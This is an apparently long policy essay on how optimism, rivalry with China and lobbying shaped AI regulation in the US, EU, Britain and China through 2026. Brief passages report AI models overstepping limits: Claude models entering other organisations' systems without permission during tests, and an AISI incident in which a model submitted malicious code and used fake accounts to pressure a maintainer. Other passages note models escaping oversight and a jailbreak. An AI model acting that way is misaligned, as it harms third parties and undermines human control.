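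Her case also shows that a government can give less weight to safety without being optimistic. An official who expects AI to do more harm than good may still oppose a delay if he thinks China will build it regardless, and his speeches could sound much like an enthusiast's. To distinguish optimism from fear of China, researchers could privately ask legislators what benefits and dangers they expect from AI, how much they fear China, and who funds their campaigns, and then track their votes. If legislators with similar donors and similar fears about China voted differently depending on how much good they expected from AI, that would be much better evidence of optimism's influence than their speeches.

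## How has optimism shaped United States AI policy?

In 2025, optimism about AI helped the Trump administration justify light regulation, but so did rivalry with China, lobbying by technology companies and a general dislike of rules. Because these pressures all pushed policy in the same direction, it is hard to measure how much optimism contributed. In 2026, they no longer did. After AI models became dangerously good at hacking, the government restricted some of the best models over the objections of many of its allies in the industry, while President Trump continued to promise enormous benefits.

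### California's 2024 veto

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered only the largest AI models. Legislators wanted to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The bill would also have required developers to be able to switch off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

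Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it. California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 even though his veto message listed AI's threats to democracy, privacy, critical infrastructure and jobs, and agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. A small model trained on biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that summarises emails, yet the bill would have covered only the huge one. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security while "curtailing the very innovation that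 fuels advancement".

That is a reasonable complaint about the bill's aim but a weaker reason to veto it, since the veto left both kinds of model without the safeguards. Newsom also had an economic interest to protect, and he noted early in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain his decision well. It is harder to tell whether lobbying changed his mind, because he would probably have published the same arguments if it had.

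### A new federal policy in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. An executive order instructs federal agencies and doesn't need a vote in Congress. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy, writing that it would promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of this aim, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The only fault in AI systems he mentioned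 was ideological bias, and he left out accidents, weapons and loss of control.

Vice President JD Vance expressed the policy most optimistically on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he told world leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He thought people at such meetings were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". This treats caution as a fault of temperament, the habit Ahola-Launonen criticises. But Vance did not promise that everyone would gain automatically. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making sure that workers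 benefit.

Trump signed the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, on stage at a Washington event hosted by a coalition of technology investors and the *All-In* podcast. The podcast's presenters include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for accelerationists.

The plan was more cautious than its launch suggested. In the copy kept by the blogger Ernest Chiang, it begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, but it also has sections on responding to AI incidents, testing the most advanced models for national security risks, and investing in biosecurity. Much of the plan was not especially accelerationist. In a background paper, the House Science Committee (2026) noted that many of its recommendations, including more computing power for researchers and better testing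 of AI, also appeared in an earlier House report that the Democrat Ted Lieu had helped to lead. The committee's Republican majority had a reason to make the plan look bipartisan, but few people in either party object to those ideas.

### The fight over preemption

Three weeks before Trump signed the plan, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from his budget bill. Under the Senate version of the ban, states that regulated AI would have risked losing federal broadband money. The margin overstates the opposition, because some supporters of the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. In *Failing the Future*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls such a ban "empty" preemption, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones.

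Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel state laws on his own, so the order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed in full, relies on lawsuits and money:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose part of their federal broadband funding as far as the law allows.
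- Other agencies must consider giving grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

In the order, Trump credited his earlier policies with "trillions of dollars of investments" and said the country was in a race with its adversaries. Most of the dangers he described came from state laws. He argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups in particular, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. He also asked for a national law that would protect children and copyright, and he exempted state laws on child safety and data centres from his proposal. The order doesn't mention catastrophic misuse of AI.

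The order gives Sacks's office a role in six of its nine sections, which is good evidence that he influenced the policy. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

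### The best case for the 2025 policy

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech for rejecting precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation". On this view, people should be free to try new things without first asking the government, and the law should deal with harm mostly after it happens. Sacks took a similar position in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to be disciplined by product liability rather than an approval process.

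Optimists can make a good argument for waiting to regulate. In early 2025 nobody knew which AI abilities would become dangerous first, and a rule based on a wrong guess can burden harmless products while missing the real threat, as Newsom feared SB 1047 would. Waiting let the government respond to the danger that appeared, which was hacking, and Trump signed an order about it within about two months. Meanwhile, companies could improve their products without waiting for a licence, and patients, students and small firms got better AI sooner.

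Critics can accept all this and still say that the government should have prepared. Testing a model doesn't require restricting it, and the Action Plan had promised such tests. When the danger came, officials had no settled procedure. They restricted two models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because the damage can exceed what a company can pay. The 2025 policy deserves only part of the credit for America's lead in AI, which already existed while Biden's order was in force.

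### The turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, dates the change in federal policy to that announcement. Anthropic let only a small group of partners use Mythos, including large technology companies and banks. The National Security Agency (NSA) was soon using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

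Trump planned to sign an executive order on such models in May. Sacks, who had left his government post in March, called him on 21 May to object, as did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI. Fortune (2026), drawing on press accounts, credits Sacks with stopping the signing.

Twelve days later Trump signed an order anyway, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he again praised American innovation and attacked "overly burdensome regulation", but he also acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Most of the order concerns hacking. It requires agencies to strengthen their defences and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws.

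The order describes a voluntary process for new models. The NSA uses secret tests to decide whether a model hacks well enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order states that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. The earlier draft may have been stricter, so the calls in May could have weakened the policy as well as delaying it.

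On 12 June the government used much stronger powers, issuing an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) says a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the directive, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told the government about it.

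Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its model GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The government allowed more than 100 approved companies to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models four days later. But it kept its new influence. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations got early access to the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government was approving releases.

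Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised this, and a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework had effectively become a licensing system. Developers could in theory refuse to take part, but after June they knew what the government might do to a company that disagreed with it.

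404 Media covered these events under the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. ("Decel" is the accelerationists' insult for their critics.) The comparison with Biden was especially awkward for Trump's supporters in the industry. The Next Web (2026) points out that Biden's administration had planned to control exports of chips and some AI models to certain countries but never tried to block a release at home.

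Still, "decel" is an exaggeration. The government held back a few models for days or weeks but did not limit how powerful later models could be. The most common complaint was unpredictability. After the restrictions ended, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, called US AI policy "still a mess". Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build when "there's a moving target".

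### What prompted the change

AI's new hacking abilities are the best-supported cause of the policy change. They appeared just before it, they are the main subject of the June order, and the NSA had seen them firsthand. Even Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 Action Plan, told The Next Web that the government's concerns were "100 percent legitimate", although he thought the government was probably overreacting.

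Public opinion probably mattered less. Americans' overall concern about AI had hardly changed since 2023, so it can't explain why the government acted in 2026. Opposition to local data centres did rise sharply that year, and Platformer reports that the backlash was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. But the June order deals with hackers, not electricity bills. Public anger may have weakened the accelerationists who opposed the order but not determined its contents.

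Some accounts blame Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, an unnamed official says a company can't tell everyone that its product might destroy the world and expect the government to stay out. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, points instead to chief executive Dario Amodei's failure to court the administration as other technology leaders had. Neither account explains why the government also delayed OpenAI's model. But the government imposed a ban on Anthropic and only made a request of OpenAI, so bad relations may have made Anthropic's treatment harsher.

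### The Accord and its deadlines

Over the summer, the companies' own tests also produced evidence of danger. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" was his administration's new term for AI.

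Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that developers of the most advanced models agreed to:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering biological, chemical and cyber threats as well as unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
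3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei described it as only a start, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

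The companies agreed on dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public its plan and dates for technical safety controls |
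| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and none sets a date by which an auditor must finish its work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without any outside audit being completed. Even so, the Accord shows that the debate had shifted. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill that would have required independent audits, and two years later it promised to hire an auditor. Optimists can support that change for their own reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and companies need the public's trust if they want people to use AI everywhere.

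### Testing four explanations

Sincere optimism, rivalry with China, lobbying and dislike of regulation could each explain both the light-touch policy of 2025 and the shift in 2026, but these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2025 | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | Officials stress AI's benefits and relax rules | They add controls only if they come to see more danger |
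| Competition with China | Few limits on American developers, strict limits on chip exports | Controls keep models from China without delaying American releases |
| Donations and lobbying | Decisions match what donors want | Controls weaken when donors object |
| Dislike of regulation | AI gets light rules, like other industries | Measures stay voluntary even when risks are serious |

Rivalry with China explains the Action Plan especially well, because the plan combined freedom for American developers with stronger enforcement of chip export controls. Optimism or dislike of regulation alone would have given the government little reason to tighten enforcement. Rivalry explains the government's actions in June 2026 less well, because the ban on foreign users also cut off allies and, as Kerry (2026) notes, conflicted with the administration's effort to export American AI. Ball told Axios, in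 *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that the thinking behind that effort was "no longer relevant to decision makers". By then, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, so withholding American models could do little to keep such skills out of China. Sacks used the rivalry to argue against the controls, saying Trump had been right in 2025 that America would win the race by being "pro-innovation".

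Of the possible causes, lobbying has the most direct evidence, because reporters established who called Trump in May and what he did next. But the calls delayed controls by only 12 days, and those controls hurt the industry. One venture capitalist told Axios that they were "hugely bearish" for investors.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz really wanted access and power, although they said in July 2024 that they would back any candidate who supported start-ups. As evidence, it cites their muted response to controls far stricter than the ones they had feared from Biden. This theory is hard to test, because a donor who wants only access could be satisfied with almost any policy. AI companies also want different things, and they don't always lobby against regulation. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for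 federal rules, for example, called for transparency and independent oversight.

Dislike of regulation explains why so much of the 2026 policy was voluntary. The June order rules out licensing, and the Accord has no penalties. But the administration also threatened to sue states and withhold their funding, banned foreigners from using two models, and helped choose who could use others. It seems to have objected mainly to rules that give companies fixed duties in advance, and much less to government interference in general.

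Some critics think optimism, or something more extreme, drove the whole policy. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) argues that a shared accelerationism united Trump with technology billionaires. He thinks, for instance, that the best explanation for cuts to federal medical research is a belief that AI will soon replace most scientists. But governments cut research budgets for many reasons, and Metcalf offers no evidence that this was the officials' reason. He also accepts that Trump may be unaware of his part in the movement.

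A milder form of optimism fits the record better. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump still promised not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. His government had learned something new about the danger of AI, but his stated hopes for it had not fallen. A sincere optimist could act this way, because learning that AI is good at hacking is no reason to expect it to produce fewer cures.

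If optimism affected policy, it probably did so by changing how much proof officials wanted. In January 2025 Trump accepted a forecast that AI dominance would promote human flourishing, without waiting for evidence. The government acted on AI hacking only after a model had shown it could hack, and it asked companies to prevent unintended hacking only after several models had done it. But the other three explanations also predict a delay, because an official who fears China or listens to donors has just as much reason to demand proof before restricting American companies.

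### Did accelerationists harm their own cause?

Leicht, who wants accelerationists to remain influential, argued in spring 2026 that their refusal to compromise would defeat them. He thought that because they had focused on whether to regulate AI and had little to offer on how, politicians would use other people's ideas when an accident or public anger eventually forced them to act. Without minimum rules, the least careful company could also turn voters against the whole industry. And pro-technology politicians would have no safety record to point to when populists in both parties attacked them in the 2028 presidential primaries.

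He recommended that accelerationists help pass a broad law in 2027, with support for workers and outside oversight of developers. He also wanted technology donors to support moderates instead of paying for campaigns against their opponents.

The events of June partly confirmed this. The administration had spent its first year trying to remove AI rules, then suddenly needed some and had to improvise. Accelerationists who had opposed every formal system of oversight got informal decisions, which they found harder to predict. But their influence did not collapse. The rules that emerged were mostly voluntary, and the main companies welcomed the June order and police themselves under the Accord.

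Leicht described the fight over domestic policy up to that point as a draw, with no ban on state laws but no substantial federal regulation either. A committed accelerationist could be content with that, because if AI is going to save many lives, a few more years of nearly unrestricted development might be worth a stricter law in 2028. Leicht's case is strongest if delay makes the eventual law much harsher than one the industry could negotiate now. There is already some sign that supporters of preemption now have to concede more. In 2025 they tried to block state laws without offering federal rules in return, but the bipartisan draft that members of Congress released in June 2026 would create federal rules and override only some state laws, for a limited time.

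## Have other governments followed the same course?

Many governments have moved in the same direction as the United States since 2023, promoting AI more and talking less about its dangers. Public enthusiasm does not explain this shift well. The European Union postponed some of its main AI rules and Britain delayed a planned law, although more people in both places are nervous about AI than excited by it. In China, where the public is enthusiastic, the government imposes binding rules and has promised more.

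### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first international AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, a few months after public concern about AI had jumped in the United States and other countries. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's opportunities in health, education and clean energy, but most of it is about risks. The participating governments, including those of the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

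At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. This gave more space to AI's benefits, but governments also became more specific in some ways about its dangers. In their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers described models that might help terrorists make biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to work out at what point such risks would become severe. Sixteen developers also promised to test their models by attacking them and to publish plans for handling severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

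The larger change came in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is mostly about access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy. It mentions risks once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's threat to reliable information. The United States and Britain refused to sign. CEPA's *AI Summitry* reports that they thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little about security.

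RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the summit's statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. The signed text leaves out existential risk but covers the environment and mentions the United Nations, so if the report is right, the United States got only part of what it wanted.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It doesn't use the words "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes is a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", which favours voluntary measures led by industry. The United States, Britain,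 China, Russia and the EU all endorsed the declaration.

The table counts how often the word "risk", including "risks" and "risk-based", appears in each final text. The EU also joined every agreement.

| Summit | Official name | Uses of "risk" | Countries that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 18 | 28 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | AI Seoul Summit | 4 | 10 |
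| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | AI Seoul Summit | 22 | 27 |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 1 | 58 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 0 | 87 |

Word counts are a crude measure, because governments can discuss a danger without calling it a risk and the texts differ in length. But the drop after Seoul is too large for either problem to explain.

This could be partly because more countries took part. A government whose citizens have few computers and little reliable electricity may reasonably worry more about missing AI's benefits than about a model escaping control. Wording that 87 countries can accept is also likely to be vague.

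Yet the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, moved the same way without any change in membership. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) contrasts the group's 2023 code of conduct, which recommended testing whether models could copy themselves, with its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, which doesn't contain the word "safety".

Kraus thinks Donald Trump's return to office was a major cause, but he also shows that France changed course earlier. In 2022 France proposed that the EU's AI law cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million to build them. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the law "could kill Mistral". French leaders may have been hopeful about AI, but they also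 had Mistral to protect.

Governments' positions matched public opinion more closely at first than they did later. Concern about AI rose in 2023, and governments then met to discuss safety. Kraus notes that Ipsos later found people becoming more positive about AI products, with a rise of ten points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024. This could have encouraged politicians to relax. But between 2025 and 2026 opinion moved against AI in most of the countries Ipsos surveyed, while in February 2026 governments agreed on the most hopeful text of the series.

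The public also had little say at the summits. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that attendance grew from 100 people at Bletchley Park to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. They argue that the New Delhi organisers still kept civil society groups out of the main discussions while giving technology executives a prominent place.

### The European Union postpones its own rules

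The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is much stricter than anything the United States has passed. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

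The pressure for a more relaxed approach to AI in Europe came from a wider argument that too much regulation was making Europe poorer. Few Europeans were asking for it out of excitement about AI. In 2024 two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, wrote reports on the EU's single market and competitiveness, and EU leaders responded by calling for a "simplification revolution". The Council of the European Union (2026), which represents national governments, counts ten packages of amendments that followed, on subjects including AI, farming and chemicals.

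The European Commission proposed the AI changes in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly for practical reasons. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and that many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the rules. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would therefore have had to meet the law's requirements before anyone had finished writing the detailed instructions for doing so.

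This is a good reason for some delay, but the economic case is weaker. The Commission estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million, which is at most about one euro per person in the EU. Savings that small won't help Europe catch up with American AI companies. Clearer rules might do more by encouraging firms to invest, but the Commission did not estimate this effect.

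It also published no full impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simpler rules but suggested an alternative, asking lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. A company doesn't need a technical standard on accuracy before it can tell people that it uses AI to judge them.

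The amendment became law in July 2026 with these changes:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

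The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when the standards arrived. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies and the public know when the duties begin. They also rejected a controversial Commission proposal to let companies skip public registration if they decided for themselves that a system in a high-risk field wasn't high-risk. The EDPB had warned that this would tempt companies to claim exemptions they didn't deserve. The final law still requires registration, but with less information.

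Opponents still regard the result as a serious retreat. Before the Commission published its proposals, 127 organisations warned in Amnesty International's *Joint statement* that the plans would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out that police forces, employers and migration authorities are already using AI, so people will spend longer without protection from bad decisions. It also warns that the change could set a precedent for companies that lose the argument over a law to try again before it takes effect.

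Defenders of the delay can answer that duties nobody is ready to enforce protect few people. That answer holds only if governments use the extra time to appoint inspectors and finish the standards. If they don't, companies will have the same argument for another delay in 2027.

People also disagree about who was behind the change. Green and left-wing members of the European Parliament said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) blames lobbying by large technology companies, resistance from member states and American trade pressure. The employers' federation BusinessEurope denied that outsiders were responsible, and its director general said in *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that the package met long-standing demands from European businesses. Both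 accounts could be true, because the Trump administration and many European firms wanted similar things. Neither account attributes much of the change to public enthusiasm.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which can turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image, went in the opposite direction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the spread of these apps as an urgent problem that particularly harms women. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It applies to companies that offer a system for making either kind of image, and to companies whose general image generator can foreseeably produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Using AI to make the images is also illegal.

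AlgorithmWatch agrees that the harm is severe but says the ban shouldn't distract people from the weaker safeguards elsewhere in the law. The two parts of the amendment may also reflect different standards of proof. Lawmakers acted quickly against fake nude images, whose victims are identifiable and can find the images online, but gave companies more time to prevent harms that are harder to see. For example, an applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly rejected may never learn why. The US government's response to AI hacking followed the same pattern.

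### Britain promotes AI and studies its dangers

Britons are among the least enthusiastic about AI. Ipsos found that the share of them excited about AI products fell eight percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Only 18% expected AI to improve the national economy over the next three to five years, and 56% expected it to make the job market worse.

The British government is much more hopeful about AI than the British public. In January 2025 it published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written at its request. He made 50 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them at least in part. These included special zones where developers could build data centres more quickly, and a twentyfold increase in the computing power available to public researchers by 2030. Clifford also recommended that regulators report each year on how they had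 helped AI innovation. Kraus contrasts the speed of this plan with the government's repeated delays to a law on AI.

A month later, soon after the Paris summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain had launched the institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and UK Parliament records describe it as the first of its kind in the world. The institute's purpose also narrowed. It announced it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation.

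The change matters to people who worry about discrimination, but the institute has continued to study danger. In December 2026 it tested hacking skills and warned that new models are harder to monitor. Its research also covers more than weapons and hackers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

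The institute has also published an investigation of an accident during one of its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. An organisation that wanted mainly to reassure people about AI would have had good reason not to publish this.

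Optimism has therefore not made the British government ignore evidence of risk. Clifford's plan itself recommended continued support for the institute. But a government can fund excellent research on risk while delaying the law that would require companies to act on the findings. British policy looks more optimistic in its rules than in its research.

### China combines enthusiasm with control

Chinese people are far more excited about AI than Britons or Americans are, for reasons that remain uncertain. Their government is also enthusiastic, but it began regulating public AI services before most democracies did. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for realistic synthetic media in January 2023 and for services such as chatbots in August 2023.

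China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require companies to use lawfully obtained training data and prevent their chatbots from producing banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and sound.

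China's chatbot rules serve political control as well as public safety. They require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban calls to overthrow the state. A rule that stops a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party doesn't make it less likely to help someone build a weapon. Economic hopes influenced the rules too. Officials softened an early draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and they exempted research on systems that the public can't use.

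In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to go further by speeding up AI legislation and setting safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

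The essay is not law, and the promised legislation could mostly concern content or industrial standards. But the warning is unlikely to be an attempt to please anxious voters, because the party doesn't face competitive elections and most Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI did not make them nervous.

### Public mood and policy compared

Countries where people are more nervous about AI have not tended to adopt stricter rules. People in Britain and the United States are among the most nervous, but neither country's rules are among the strictest. The table uses Ipsos figures for 2026, except for China, whose figures are from 2025.

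| Place | Excited | Nervous | Recent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 84% | Less than half | Binding rules for public AI services, with more promised |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | A broad binding law in the EU, with important duties postponed |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | Promotion, government testing and a delayed AI law |
| North America | 29% | 65% | Mostly voluntary federal commitments in the United States |

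The least nervous country in the table has some of the tightest controls, while the two most nervous places rely largely on voluntary measures. Strict rules might make the public calmer, but people in Japan are optimistic about AI's effect on jobs even though their government passed a law in 2025 mainly to promote the technology.

Four places are too few to measure how much influence public opinion has, especially when they differ in many other ways. China is a poor test of whether an enthusiastic public weakens regulation, because its government would probably control chatbots whatever people thought of them. Britain and the EU are more informative, since their politicians have to win elections. Both gave businesses more time or freedom while many voters were uneasy about AI. They could do this partly because AI rarely decided how people voted.

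The public may have more influence over policy on particular harms than over AI policy as a whole. Even the European politicians who most disliked the Digital Omnibus welcomed its ban on nudification apps. Voters can easily understand the ban, and it costs most companies little, whereas few people will notice that an employer has 16 more months to document its hiring software.

Fear of falling behind explains why governments promote AI better than public enthusiasm does. CEPA notes that only 20% of European companies used AI in 2025 and that Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power. French ministers had the same fear about Mistral. But this fear doesn't determine how strictly a government will regulate AI. Chinese leaders also worried about falling behind after AlphaGo's victories, and they invested heavily in AI and then regulated it.

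## What happened when AI's enthusiasts spent money on the 2026 elections?

Some of AI's richest enthusiasts set up a campaign fund of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. It backed several winners in early primaries, but three of its four candidates in close races lost in November. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to tell how many of the enthusiasts' defeats had anything to do with AI.

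### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Investors and executives launched it in August 2025. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the main donors from official filings. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

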